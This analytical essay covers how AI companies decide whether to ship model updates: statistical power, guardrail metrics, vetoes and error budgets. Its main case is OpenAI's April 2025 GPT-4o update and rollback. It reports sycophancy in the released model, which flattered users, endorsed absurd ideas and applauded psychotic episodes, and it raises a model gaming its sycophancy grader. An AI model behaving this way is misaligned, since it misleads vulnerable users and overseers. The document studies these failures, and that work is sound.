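A report only bears on a release decision if staff can connect it to a release, and dates alone can mislead them. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man who had bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, came to believe in April 2025 that he had made contact with a conscious being inside OpenAI's software and that the company had killed it. On 25 April he told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood". Police shot him dead that day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update on the same day, but Taylor's beliefs seem to have taken hold before then, so attributing his death to the update because the dates match could be a mistake.

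Raine signed up for ChatGPT in 2024, began discussing suicide with it in March 2025 and died in April. OpenAI changed the model repeatedly during that time. To know which version wrote each reply, a company must store the version number with it. The company can then give the old and new versions the same conversation up to the point where it went wrong and compare their next replies. That would show whether the update made a bad answer more likely, but not whether the answer changed what the person did.

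Doubt about causation is reasonable in most individual cases. A service with 800 million weekly users will have many who are about to become mentally ill for unrelated reasons, and some will talk to the chatbot more because they are unwell. OpenAI makes a similar point in describing emotional distress as universal in human societies. Mental health professionals who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries thought the company might still be understating the risk. They said the people most vulnerable to constant validation were those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. If so, a user's existing vulnerability is a poor reason to discard a report, because every release reaches such people and an update that harms only them is still harmful.

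### From cases to a rate

Even with a perfect file of cases, a company could not tell whether a model was getting more dangerous, because the number of cases also depends on how many people use the model and how hard anyone looks for them. In October 2025, Nolan cited researchers' count of at least 17 reported delusional spirals, at least three of them involving ChatGPT. Within weeks, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported nearly 50 crises for ChatGPT alone. The definitions differ, but much of the increase probably came from more searching.

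Press and court attention can also raise incident counts. A tally of lawsuits would count the single attack at Tumbler Ridge at least 20 times. Disclosure raises counts too. When OpenAI revealed that Chinese officials had used ChatGPT in campaigns to intimidate dissidents, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's public incident monitor added an entry, *Chinese Officials Use ChatGPT for Cross-Border Intimidation and Disinformation Campaigns* (2026). A company that never investigated such misuse would have had fewer recorded incidents. Good outcomes rarely make news. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* relays the complaint that journalists who write about chatbots and suicide ignore a study in which 3% of chatbot users said, unprompted, that the bot had stopped them from attempting suicide. The researchers collected those data in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed,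 so they are weak evidence about current models, but the complaint about selective coverage is fair.

A company can estimate how often a problem occurs by sampling from all conversations, whether or not anyone complained. OpenAI's safety systems team did this after launching GPT-5 in August 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 27 October, explains that the company wrote detailed guides to signs of trouble, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and then estimated how often the signs occurred.

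| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million weekly users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding up the last column would count some people more than once. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* describes "millions" of people showing emotional dependence or plans for self-harm, whereas the combined number from the table is between 1.2 and 2.4 million.

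The rate also depends on whether users or messages are counted. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of users but only 0.01% of messages. If the affected users write as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows a sign, or one in 35 if they write five times as many. A reviewer who read a single message from an affected user would therefore usually see no sign.

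OpenAI warns that its figures are initial estimates and may change materially, mainly because, as a footnote explains, catching most of the rare cases means accepting many false alarms. If 700 of 1,000,000 users (0.07%) are affected, a classifier that catches 90% of them flags 630. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,300 users, that adds 9,993 false flags, and only about 6% of the 10,623 total flags are right. These error rates are hypothetical because OpenAI has not published its own, but they would be respectable for a task like this. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 0.06% of unaffected users.

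Counting every flag as a case would put the rate at 1.06%, fifteen times the true rate. Staff can subtract the false flags they expect, but a small error in the expected false-flag rate greatly changes the result. If they assumed a false-flag rate of 1% when it was really 1.1%, they would see 11,622 flags and conclude that 0.18% of users were affected, more than double the true share. If the false-flag rate were really 0.9%, they would see fewer flags than they expected from false alarms alone, and the calculation would give a negative number of affected users.

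Human readers can correct the estimate. If they check 500 flagged users at random, they should find about 30 real cases, which is enough to put the share of correct flags at roughly 4% to 8%. The missed cases are much harder to measure, because those 70 people are scattered among nearly 990,000 unflagged users, about one in 14,000. A sample can thus give a usable rate with moderate effort, but finding every affected person would take far more work. Across 800 million users, the same classifier would produce 8.5 million flags a week, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 17,000 full-time reviewers.

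To estimate harm from the rate of people in distress, one also needs to know how often ChatGPT answered them badly. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, compared with the version of 15 August, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 560,000 people got one relevant answer a week, there would still be 19,600 bad answers a week in the first case and 1,960 in the second. The standard is also somewhat uncertain, because clinicians judging whether replies were acceptable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

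Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing its method in detail, not explaining why it left out problems such as substance abuse, and not committing to regular updates. OpenAI had cautioned that later figures might not be comparable. Adler, quoted in Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis*, objects more broadly that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. His objection fits the 65% figure better than the 0.07% figure, which brought OpenAI a week of negative headlines. But Georgetown Law also asked how many complaints about sycophancy OpenAI had logged in the past year and how quickly it had resolved them, and the October post contains neither number.

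## Rules for combining the two signals

When an update raises the return rate but also harms a few more people, the company has to weigh two numbers in different units. Companies have four main rules for doing this, most of them borrowed from ordinary software. They can combine everything into one weighted score, or require one metric to improve while the others stay within set margins. They can also let certain named harms block a release however large the gain, or tolerate a fixed number of incidents and stop releasing once that number is reached. All four rules require the company to know whether harm has changed, which is much harder to determine than whether usage has changed.

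### What a week of testing can detect

A hypothetical chatbot has 100 million weekly users. The company gives an update to 1 million of them at random for a week and compares them with 1 million users of the old version. In this example, the update raises the true return rate from 60% to 60.5%, but it also doubles the true rate of a serious harm, such as a hospital admission after a conversation that reinforced a delusion, from 1 to 2 per 100,000 users a week. The company doesn't know these rates. It has only the counts from the two groups, which would differ a little even if everyone had the same version.

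The standard error measures how large such chance differences usually are. For two groups of n users with rates p₁ and p₂, it is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

The standard error for the change in return rate is 0.07 percentage points, so the half-point rise is about 7 standard errors from zero. Analysts usually call a difference statistically significant once it passes about 2 standard errors, because chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. For the harm, there would typically be about 10 cases in the old group and 20 in the new one. The standard error of that difference is 5.5 cases, so the difference is only 1.8 standard errors. Staff would see a clear gain in usage and a rise in harm that could still be due to chance.

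A larger test would help. Its power is the chance that it detects a real effect of a given size, and the customary target of 80% requires about

n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

users in each group, where 7.85 reflects the 5% threshold and the 80% target. The rise in the return rate needs about 150,000 users per group. The doubling of the harm needs about 2.4 million. If the company hears of only a tenth of the cases, it needs about 24 million per group, so the two groups together would take in nearly half of all its users.

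A test can find no cases even when the true rate is above zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no cases among n users is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is 3. Zero cases among 1,000,000 users is therefore compatible with a rate of about 3 per million, or 300 people a week once everyone has the update.

### Harm that is common enough to measure

A test too small to detect an increase in rare harms can still detect an increase in more common ones. Suppose a company tracks an early sign of harm that appears in 0.07% of users, the share OpenAI estimated for possible psychosis or mania, and an update raises that rate by a fifth. With a million users in each group, the expected counts are 700 and 840, a difference of about 3.6 standard errors. The test the company is already running would usually detect that increase if the company counts the sign accurately.

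The classifier's accuracy greatly affects how clearly an increase shows up in the data. The earlier classifier, which catches 90% of affected users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, would flag about 10,623 people in one group and 10,748 in the other. For the same real increase, the measured difference would shrink to 0.9 standard errors.

| What the company counts | Old version, per million | New version, per million | Standard errors from zero | Users per group for 80% power |
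| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returning users | 600,000 | 605,000 | 7.2 | 150,000 |
| Serious harm, every case known | 10 | 20 | 1.8 | 2.4 million |
| Serious harm, a tenth reported | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 24 million |
| Early sign, measured accurately | 700 | 840 | 3.6 | 620,000 |
| Early sign, with 1% false flags | 10,623 | 10,748 | 0.9 | 11 million |

Human review can repair most of that damage. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 21,000 or so flagged users and always judged correctly, they would confirm about 630 cases in one group and 756 in the other, a difference of 3.4 standard errors. That would take about 45 full-time reviewers one week. The reviewers shouldn't know which version each user had, because their expectations could create the difference.

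An update can also change how well the classifier works. If the new version's writing style makes trouble harder to spot, and the classifier catches 70% of its cases instead of 90%, the confirmed counts become 630 for the old version and 588 for the new one, and harm appears to have fallen. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes this problem for language models that grade other models' answers. When the grader is equally accurate on both versions, its errors only rescale the measured effect, but unequal accuracy can reverse its sign. Testing more users makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

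Flattery is even easier to measure, because staff can provoke it deliberately. If one version agrees with mistaken users 40% of the time and another does so 50% of the time, about 400 test questions per version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI launched its April 2025 update without such a test, although it could have gathered enough data for one.

### One weighted score

The simplest rule combines both signals into one score. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu, who ran experiments at Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn, call such a score an overall evaluation criterion, a quantitative measure of an experiment's objective. They recommend a single metric, possibly a weighted combination of several. Microsoft's search engine Bing weighs revenue against measures of user experience such as sessions per user, because revenue alone would reward covering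 the page with advertisements. In 2012 a longer advertisement headline raised Bing's revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States, without significantly hurting the main user-experience metrics.

For the chatbot, a minimal version would be

score = v × ΔU − c × ΔH

where ΔU is the number of extra returning users, ΔH the number of extra serious cases, and v and c are the values the company puts on one of each. It launches if the score is positive. *A/B Agent* (2026), on software that designs and refines business experiments automatically, uses the same idea with a factor, λ, that sets the penalty when guardrail metrics get worse.

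Launching the hypothetical update to everybody would bring 500,000 more returning users and 1,000 more serious cases a week. The score is positive only if c/v is below 500. So a company that knew both figures and launched would be valuing the avoidance of one serious case at less than 500 returning users, even if nobody had written down that tradeoff. Any other benefits of the update, such as better medical answers, would also count towards the score and change the threshold.

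Companies put a dollar value on some failures. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on running reliable online services, gives the example of a service with $1 million in revenue that could raise the share of requests it answers successfully from 99.9% to 99.99%. The extra 0.09% is worth $900, so the improvement is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Google can calculate this for advertising because each failed request loses a known amount of revenue. A psychiatric admission has no comparable dollar value, and much of the harm falls on people outside the company. I still think it is an advantage of the weighted score that it states the trade-off as a number, because colleagues can dispute a written number.

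A company can choose a good value for c and still launch an update it should reject. Suppose it sets c at 1,000 returning users per case, twice the break-even figure, so that it ought to reject the update. In the test, the gain is 5,000 returning users, give or take about 700. The ten extra cases count as a loss of 10,000, give or take almost 5,500. The score would be positive, and the company would launch, about 18% of the time. If the company heard of only a tenth of the cases and didn't correct for the missing ones, it would launch about 98% of the time. Multiplying the reports by ten would remove the bias but also multiply the noise, and the company would still launch the harmful update about 39% of the time.

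Choosing metrics for convenience tends to leave rare harms out of the score. The book chapter *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) says that metrics must be measurable within the experiment, sensitive enough and timely. A return rate meets all three conditions, but an injury revealed by a lawsuit four months later meets none. Leaving the injury out of the formula has the same effect as setting c to zero.

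### A gain with guardrails

Under the next rule, usage can't buy unlimited harm. The company names a success metric that must improve and guardrail metrics that must not get worse by more than a set margin. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the version in use at the music service Spotify. It recommends shipping a change only if all of these hold:

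- at least one success metric has significantly improved;
- every guardrail metric has passed a non-inferiority test;
- no success, guardrail or other monitored metric has significantly deteriorated;
- no check on the experiment itself, such as whether the groups are the right size, has failed.

A non-inferiority test requires positive evidence that any worsening is smaller than the margin, M. For a harm rate, with the usual 5% error level, the company releases only if

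measured increase + 1.645 × standard error < M

A deterioration test, by contrast, stops the release only if there is significant evidence that things got worse. With 1,000,000 users per group, it would miss the real doubling of harm more than half the time. With 100,000 per group, the expected counts would be one case against two, and the test would almost never stop the release. A company that treats "no significant increase in harm" as evidence of safety can therefore pass its own test by making it small. A small test would fail under a non-inferiority rule, which requires evidence that the release is not unacceptably worse.

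Suppose both groups had 10 cases. The measured increase would be zero, but the upper limit would still be about 7 extra cases per million, or 74% above the old rate. If the company's margin were a 50% increase, the update would fail. The test would need about 5 million users per group to give a harmless update an 80% chance of passing. With a margin of 10%, it would need about 124 million per group, more users than the chatbot has. For rare harms, the company must accept a wide margin, run a very large test or use a more common sign of the same harm as its guardrail.

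In Spotify's illustrative set of metrics, minutes of music played is the success metric and minutes of podcasts is the guardrail. The share of users who suffer a crash gets only the deterioration test, which is the weaker standard, even though it is the one metric listed that measures something plainly bad for users. A crash is an annoyance on a music service, but the same choice of test would matter much more for a chatbot.

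Product teams working with language models still report the weaker kind of evidence. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two rounds of A/B tests on a model that suggests code edits. The first round found "no statistically significant regression" in measures such as accepted suggestions and recurring engagement. In the second, users accepted and kept slightly less of the suggested code, but the drop was not statistically significant. These tests are useful checks on a coding tool, but by themselves they can't show that nothing got worse.

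*SafeStart* (2026) applies the stronger test to harmful answers. It evaluates a way of running language models with less computation, by activating fewer of their specialised parts, while preserving their refusals. The method passes if the upper limit on the rise in harmful responses, compared with the original model, stays below 3 percentage points. Comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt removes a good deal of noise, but the margin is still a choice about how much harm to accept. On 1,000 prompts it allows almost 30 more harmful answers, and whether that's tolerable depends on what the answers contain and how often real users send similar prompts.

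Companies can easily overlook that each guardrail they add makes a harmless update more likely to fail. Schultzberg and colleagues show that if ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a change that harms none of them has only about a 10.7% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing all ten. To restore 80% power overall with one success metric and G guardrails, each test needs power of 1 − 0.2/(G + 1). With ten guardrails that is about 98%, which requires roughly 2.3 times as many users as 80% power does. If a company doesn't plan for the larger sample, harmless updates will fail repeatedly and its staff will come to see guardrails as a nuisance.

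Crossing a guardrail often doesn't stop a release. At Airbnb, a change that fails a guardrail goes to the affected teams for further analysis, according to InfoQ (2021). *AgentX* (2026), on automated testing of recommendation systems, describes a "guardrail veto" that blocks a change outright only when a metric deteriorates severely. If the deterioration is moderate, staff can grant an exception when the gain is large enough. Allowing exceptions is sensible when a hundred metrics produce regular false alarms, but it also lets a large gain offset a deterioration, as in a weighted score, without anyone having to state the weight.

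### Looking every day

The formulas so far assume that staff analyse the data once, at the end, but in practice they check a dashboard every morning. If two versions are identical and an analyst checks ten times at the 5% level, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding is about 19%. Frequent checks of the return rate therefore produce imaginary improvements. Frequent checks on harm can produce false alarms, or false reassurance if the company plans to expand the release on the first day that harm looks low enough.

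Testing many metrics or many candidate models also raises the chance of a false positive. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. In the second round of Copilot tests, the new system reduced dismissed suggestions by 10.06% per user, but the reduction was no longer significant after the correction.

When companies check the data repeatedly, they use sequential tests, which set a stricter standard at each check to keep the total error within bounds. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) uses one for continuous monitoring, and its most cautious option expands the release only to the smallest group size that any metric recommends. In their simulations, Schultzberg and colleagues test for deterioration sequentially but judge success only once, at the end. This approach would also suit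 a chatbot, since there is good reason to stop an update early if it causes harm and much less reason to rush it because people seem to like it.

Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe how LinkedIn automates the decision to enlarge a release. The system calculates the risk of giving a feature to a share q of traffic as

R(q) = |δ| × g(r) × h(q)

Here δ is the relative change in a metric, r is the share of traffic the feature affects, and g and h apply minimum values to r and q so that a very bad feature doesn't look safe just because few people have it. A sequential test then compares R(q) with the largest daily damage the company will tolerate. The formula uses the absolute value of δ, so an unexpectedly large improvement also counts as a risk. Xu and colleagues adopted this rule after seeing apparent improvements that turned out to be bad, and it would also be useful when a chatbot's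 return rate jumps.

The default settings are less suitable for serious harm. LinkedIn accepts up to a 20% chance of enlarging a release that is too risky and only a 1% chance of holding back a safe one, because it can identify bad features quickly. If the data remain inconclusive after seven days, the system assumes there is no effect and recommends going ahead. When Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments, the system would have enlarged 58% after one day, and a full week of data gave the same recommendation each time. That is good evidence for metrics that respond within days. But if a harm takes weeks to surface, the company should expect seven inconclusive days from a dangerous update as well as a safe one.

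### Vetoes for named harms

Under a veto, a specified finding stops a release regardless of the usage figures. Failures of type h must not exceed a limit Lₕ, and the condition does not include ΔU. Google distinguishes between two faults in a contacts application that might produce the same number of errors. Engineers fix the problem while the service runs if profile pictures sometimes fail to load, but taking the whole service down is appropriate if one user can see another's private contacts. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) reports that Microsoft lets teams have a rollout shut down automatically when its effect is "extremely harmful", meaning a dramatic fall in key metrics.

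Vetoes make sense because a single incident can be informative on its own. If a transcript shows a chatbot coaching a teenager in a method of suicide, the company doesn't need a control group to know that the model can do this. Counting incidents gives that transcript the same weight as a vague complaint, and so discards most of the information in it.

A rule allowing no serious incidents wouldn't work for the hypothetical chatbot. Its old version produces about 10 cases per million users a week, so it would pass only about once in 22,000 weeks. Companies therefore tend to tie vetoes to pre-launch tests, in which staff create the dangerous situation on purpose rather than waiting for it to arise.

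The limit can be loose even there. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes an automatic gate that holds or rolls back a language-model application when it misses fixed thresholds, including task success of at least 80% and a safety pass rate of at least 95%. It calls the safety threshold near-zero tolerance and says the remaining 5% allows for borderline queries. But one failure in 20 is a lot if the failures are serious, and five awkward refusals lower the pass rate as much as five sets of dangerous instructions. Setting a separate limit for each kind of failure would distinguish between them.

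A pre-launch test is also useful only if its results predict what happens to real users. Schultzberg (2026) works out when a company may skip the A/B test and rely on offline evaluations alone. If x is the change in the test score and τ the true effect on users, with positive values meaning improvement, the rule is:

- ship if the probability that τ ≤ 0, given x, is at most α;
- drop the change if the probability that τ > 0, given x, is at most α;
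- otherwise run an A/B test.

A company has to learn those probabilities from many earlier changes for which it measured both x and τ, even if the test agrees with human judges about individual answers. When Schultzberg applied the rule to 183 past experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive, the scores predicted the real outcomes so weakly that every change went to an A/B test. In his examples, τ measures outcomes such as engagement, revenue or solved support requests. The method could also be applied to harm, but few companies will have measured harm well enough across enough releases to estimate how x relates to it. Until they do, they have good reason to stop a release that fails a safety test, but much less reason to approve one because it passes.

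A company that ships on test scores alone no longer measures the real effect of its changes, so it can't learn whether the scores still predict that effect. Schultzberg proposes sending a random share of the changes to an A/B test anyway. Even then, a veto's main weakness is that it covers only the harms somebody thought to name. It also needs someone with the authority to use it.

### A budget of tolerated incidents

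Google's reliability engineers start from the assumption that some failures will happen and ask how many are acceptable. They set a target for the share of requests a service must answer successfully, and the remainder is the error budget:

budget = 1 − target

Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, gives the rule for an imaginary game. With a target of 99.9% and a million requests in four weeks, the error budget is 1,000 errors. If the service exceeds it, the team halts all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until performance recovers. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written investigation, and disputes go to the chief technology officer. Google Cloud (2018) adds that such a freeze can be seen as a last resort.

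The budget gives the people who want to launch a reason to care about failures, since a bad release this month may delay their launch next month. Google acknowledges that this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop launches, and that a team that has trouble launching may choose to loosen the target.

The rule is also harder to apply to harm, because nobody records harm automatically as servers record failed requests. Suppose the chatbot company sets a budget of 1.5 serious cases per 100,000 users a week, or 6,000 cases over four weeks. The old version would use 4,000 of these. The update, at 2,000 a week, would use up the budget in three weeks. But if users reported only a tenth of the cases, the company would record 800 after four weeks and conclude that it had used 13% of the budget. A team that improved its reporting would record more cases and might have its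 next launch blocked as a result. To avoid this, the company can estimate the number of cases from a random sample of conversations, as OpenAI did for its rates in October 2025, and count that estimate against the budget instead of the number of complaints.

A budget does have the statistical advantage of drawing on every user. After the update reaches all 100 million people, serious cases rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a week, which is far too large a jump to be chance. Other causes, such as a burst of press coverage, are harder to exclude. Xia and colleagues warn that seasonal effects and other features released at the same time can bias any before-and-after comparison.

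Keeping some users on the old version solves much of this. LinkedIn sometimes does so for a month or more after a launch, typically with about 5% of users, to learn whether an effect lasts. If the chatbot company held back 5 million people and counted every case, the measured increase from the doubling would be 6.7 standard errors above zero after a week, or 2.1 if only a tenth of cases were reported. By then, the 95 million users of the update would have suffered about 950 additional serious cases. A pre-launch test with 2.4 million people per group would have had an 80% chance of detecting the same doubling, with about 24 additional serious cases.

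## From A/B test to withdrawal: GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI had strong usage figures for a new version of GPT-4o, but some of its expert testers felt uneasy about the model. The company had no settled rule for weighing the usage figures against the testers' unease. It released the version to all users and withdrew it within days. OpenAI published an account of the decision on 2 May, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries published another in November. The two accounts agree on the outcome but differ on how clear the warning was.

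### How HH won

To improve GPT-4o's science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition, OpenAI's engineers had trained many candidate versions, each in a slightly different way. They chose the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and gave them to some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

When several candidates are A/B tested at once, the test helps choose which one to release. Suppose five candidates are equally useful, differ at random in how much they flatter, and gain returning users only through flattery. A precise test would pick the most flattering one, on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in flattery. OpenAI's safety tests couldn't have removed such a candidate beforehand, because nothing in the launch process specifically measured sycophancy.

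The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tested HH in a hands-on "vibe check". A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. The eagerness may have helped HH in the A/B test, since a chatbot that always offers another step gives people a reason to stay or come back.

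OpenAI already had much of what it needed for a sycophancy test. Its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour, some of its researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, and work on sycophancy evaluations had begun. Anthropic had developed such an evaluation in 2022. But OpenAI had not made any of its own work part of the launch process, so it had to decide whether subjective impressions alone were enough reason to hold back an update that scored well on tests and that users liked. OpenAI launched the update, and a week later called that the wrong decision.

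The decision was less obviously wrong at the time. A company that held back every version some tester disliked might release very little, and OpenAI hasn't said how often testers' earlier concerns had proved right. Without that record, nobody could say how much weight the testers' view deserved.

OpenAI makes the warning sound faint. It says some testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The reporters mention the channel before they describe the launch, but don't say when it was created. OpenAI also concedes that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Both accounts could be accurate if people discussed the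 problem in Slack and nobody recorded it as a finding in the launch review.

If the testers had only a vague unease, OpenAI mainly needed better tests. But if a whole team had identified the fault and been overruled, OpenAI could overrule a new test's results too, unless someone had the authority to stop a launch because of them.

The accounts also differ on the cause. OpenAI blames user feedback combined with other changes, such as those to memory and data freshness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff found one cause, training that put too much weight on exchanges users liked. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the episode as a gap in its measurements, though it admits that it made a choice. Some of the newspaper's sources spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

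### From release to rollback

OpenAI's account and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running list of changes to ChatGPT's models, give the following sequence.

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 24 | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals; concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended |
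| Late Sunday 27 | Changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 | Began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 | Recorded the reversal in its release notes |

OpenAI describes no stage between the small A/B test and the general release. It completed the rollout by the day after it began, leaving almost no time to learn from the first users before the rest got the update. It expected the change to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. In the release notes, OpenAI said GPT-4o was now "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

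Users complained about the update at once. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentions an experiment in which the chatbot applauded acute psychotic episodes.

The A/B test missed something that users noticed within hours. One plausible reason is that people in the test judged answers to their own questions, where a little praise can seem deserved. After the launch, people could show one another absurd answers and try to provoke more. The complaints also came from users whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal, and who may not have been typical. Neither account reports that ratings or return rates fell that weekend. The average user quite possibly still liked HH when OpenAI withdrew it.

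If so, OpenAI reversed the launch on the kind of evidence it had discounted a few days earlier. Its testers had said the model was off, and now the public was saying so much more loudly. These were mostly complaints that the model's personality was irritating and untrustworthy. OpenAI could act on them without establishing that anyone had been injured, which made this withdrawal much quicker than one that depends on incident reports could be.

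OpenAI could change the system prompt within hours, and it says this mitigated much of the harm. But its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that system prompts, though easy to modify, affect a model's answers less than further training does. Replacing the model took longer, but still only about one of the four days between the end of the rollout and the end of the rollback. OpenAI spent most of the remaining time finding out what was wrong and deciding what to do, so faster engineering would have saved a day at most.

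### Why OpenAI went back only to GG

OpenAI restored the version from 27 March, which staff called GG. The company described it as "more balanced", which it was compared with HH. But Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of those updates.

OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the model's gains in mathematics, science and coding over earlier versions. The previous GPT-4o update in OpenAI's release notes dates from 29 January, and going back to it would have removed two months of improvements, including better code and closer attention to detailed instructions. In an ordinary program, an engineer can often undo one faulty change and keep the others. But training mixes a model's manner and abilities in the same weights, so OpenAI could not restore the January version's manner without also returning to its weaker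 mathematics.

This trade might have been easier for OpenAI than it seems to have been. On 16 April it had released o3 and o4-mini, which were particularly strong at mathematics and coding. People with access to them could have used them for hard problems and an older GPT-4o for ordinary conversation. But users would have had to choose between models, and most people use the default.

Instead, OpenAI adjusted GG's system prompt. The company's release notes list no new GPT-4o model between the rollback and the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August, only a 12 May change to the instructions for generating images. Going by those notes, GG, which OpenAI's chief executive had called too sycophantic, remained the default for 100 days after the rollback.

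The GPT-5 system card gives some idea of how much sycophancy remained. On a fixed set of conversations that could provoke flattery, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic answers was 69% lower with GPT-5 among free users and 75% lower among paying users. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates and has published no comparable score for HH, so the figures can't show how much sycophancy the rollback removed.

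### What OpenAI promised

In its first explanation, on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Tracking long-term satisfaction would help detect flattery that pleases users at first and annoys them later, but not cases where users stay happy with a delusion, as the people who emailed Altman in March had.

The account of 2 May contained the promise to block launches over behaviour problems, on proxy measurements if necessary and despite good A/B results, and the plan for an "alpha" phase before some releases. OpenAI also promised:

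- to add sycophancy tests to the launch process;
- to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- to improve offline evaluations and A/B experiments, and to test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;

- to announce even subtle updates, with an explanation of their known limitations.

The blocking promise matters most because it would have changed the decision about HH. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because OpenAI didn't say how bad a result must be to stop a release or who would decide.

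### What the later releases show

The first sign of change came within six weeks, when OpenAI rolled back a new version of o4-mini on 6 June 2025. It had released that version less than a week earlier to improve the length of the model's answers. Automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, which software puts on possibly disallowed material, and this led to the withdrawal without any public ridicule. OpenAI hasn't said how large the increase was. The reversal would also have inconvenienced fewer people because o4-mini wasn't ChatGPT's default model.

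OpenAI also added a sycophancy test, as the GPT-5 results show, and began to measure sycophancy directly in its A/B tests, which fixed a defect in the April test. The company used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same grader produced the offline result, part of the improvement may come from the model learning to score well with that grader. The drop in live conversations is better evidence because it comes from a random sample of answers to real users.

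OpenAI's later system cards for ChatGPT's everyday models contain no section on sycophancy: *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August 2026 update. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally. It publishes results for emotional reliance and for conversations with people in mental distress, which overlap with sycophancy, but a model can flatter someone's business plan without failing either test.

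The same four documents show that OpenAI released some models after a behaviour or safety score had fallen. The table gives some of these declines as the share of answers that broke OpenAI's policies. "Previous" means the everyday model that the new version was replacing.

| Release | Test | Previous version | New version | Result with real users before launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Emotional reliance | 1.4% | 5.5% | Also worse, with low confidence |
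| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Mental health | 5.6% | 11.7% | Slightly better, with low confidence |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Self-harm | 7.7% | 10.5% | No increase observed |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | 0.5% | 3.7% | No increase observed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm, simulated conversations | 3.3% | 9.9% | No increase observed |

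OpenAI built these tests from difficult cases, so the percentages are far higher than they would be in ordinary use. The releases also improved in other ways. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on OpenAI's hardest prompts. GPT-5.1 Instant was still far better than the August 2025 version of GPT-5, released three months earlier, which failed the emotional-reliance test 31% of the time and the mental-health test 75% of the time.

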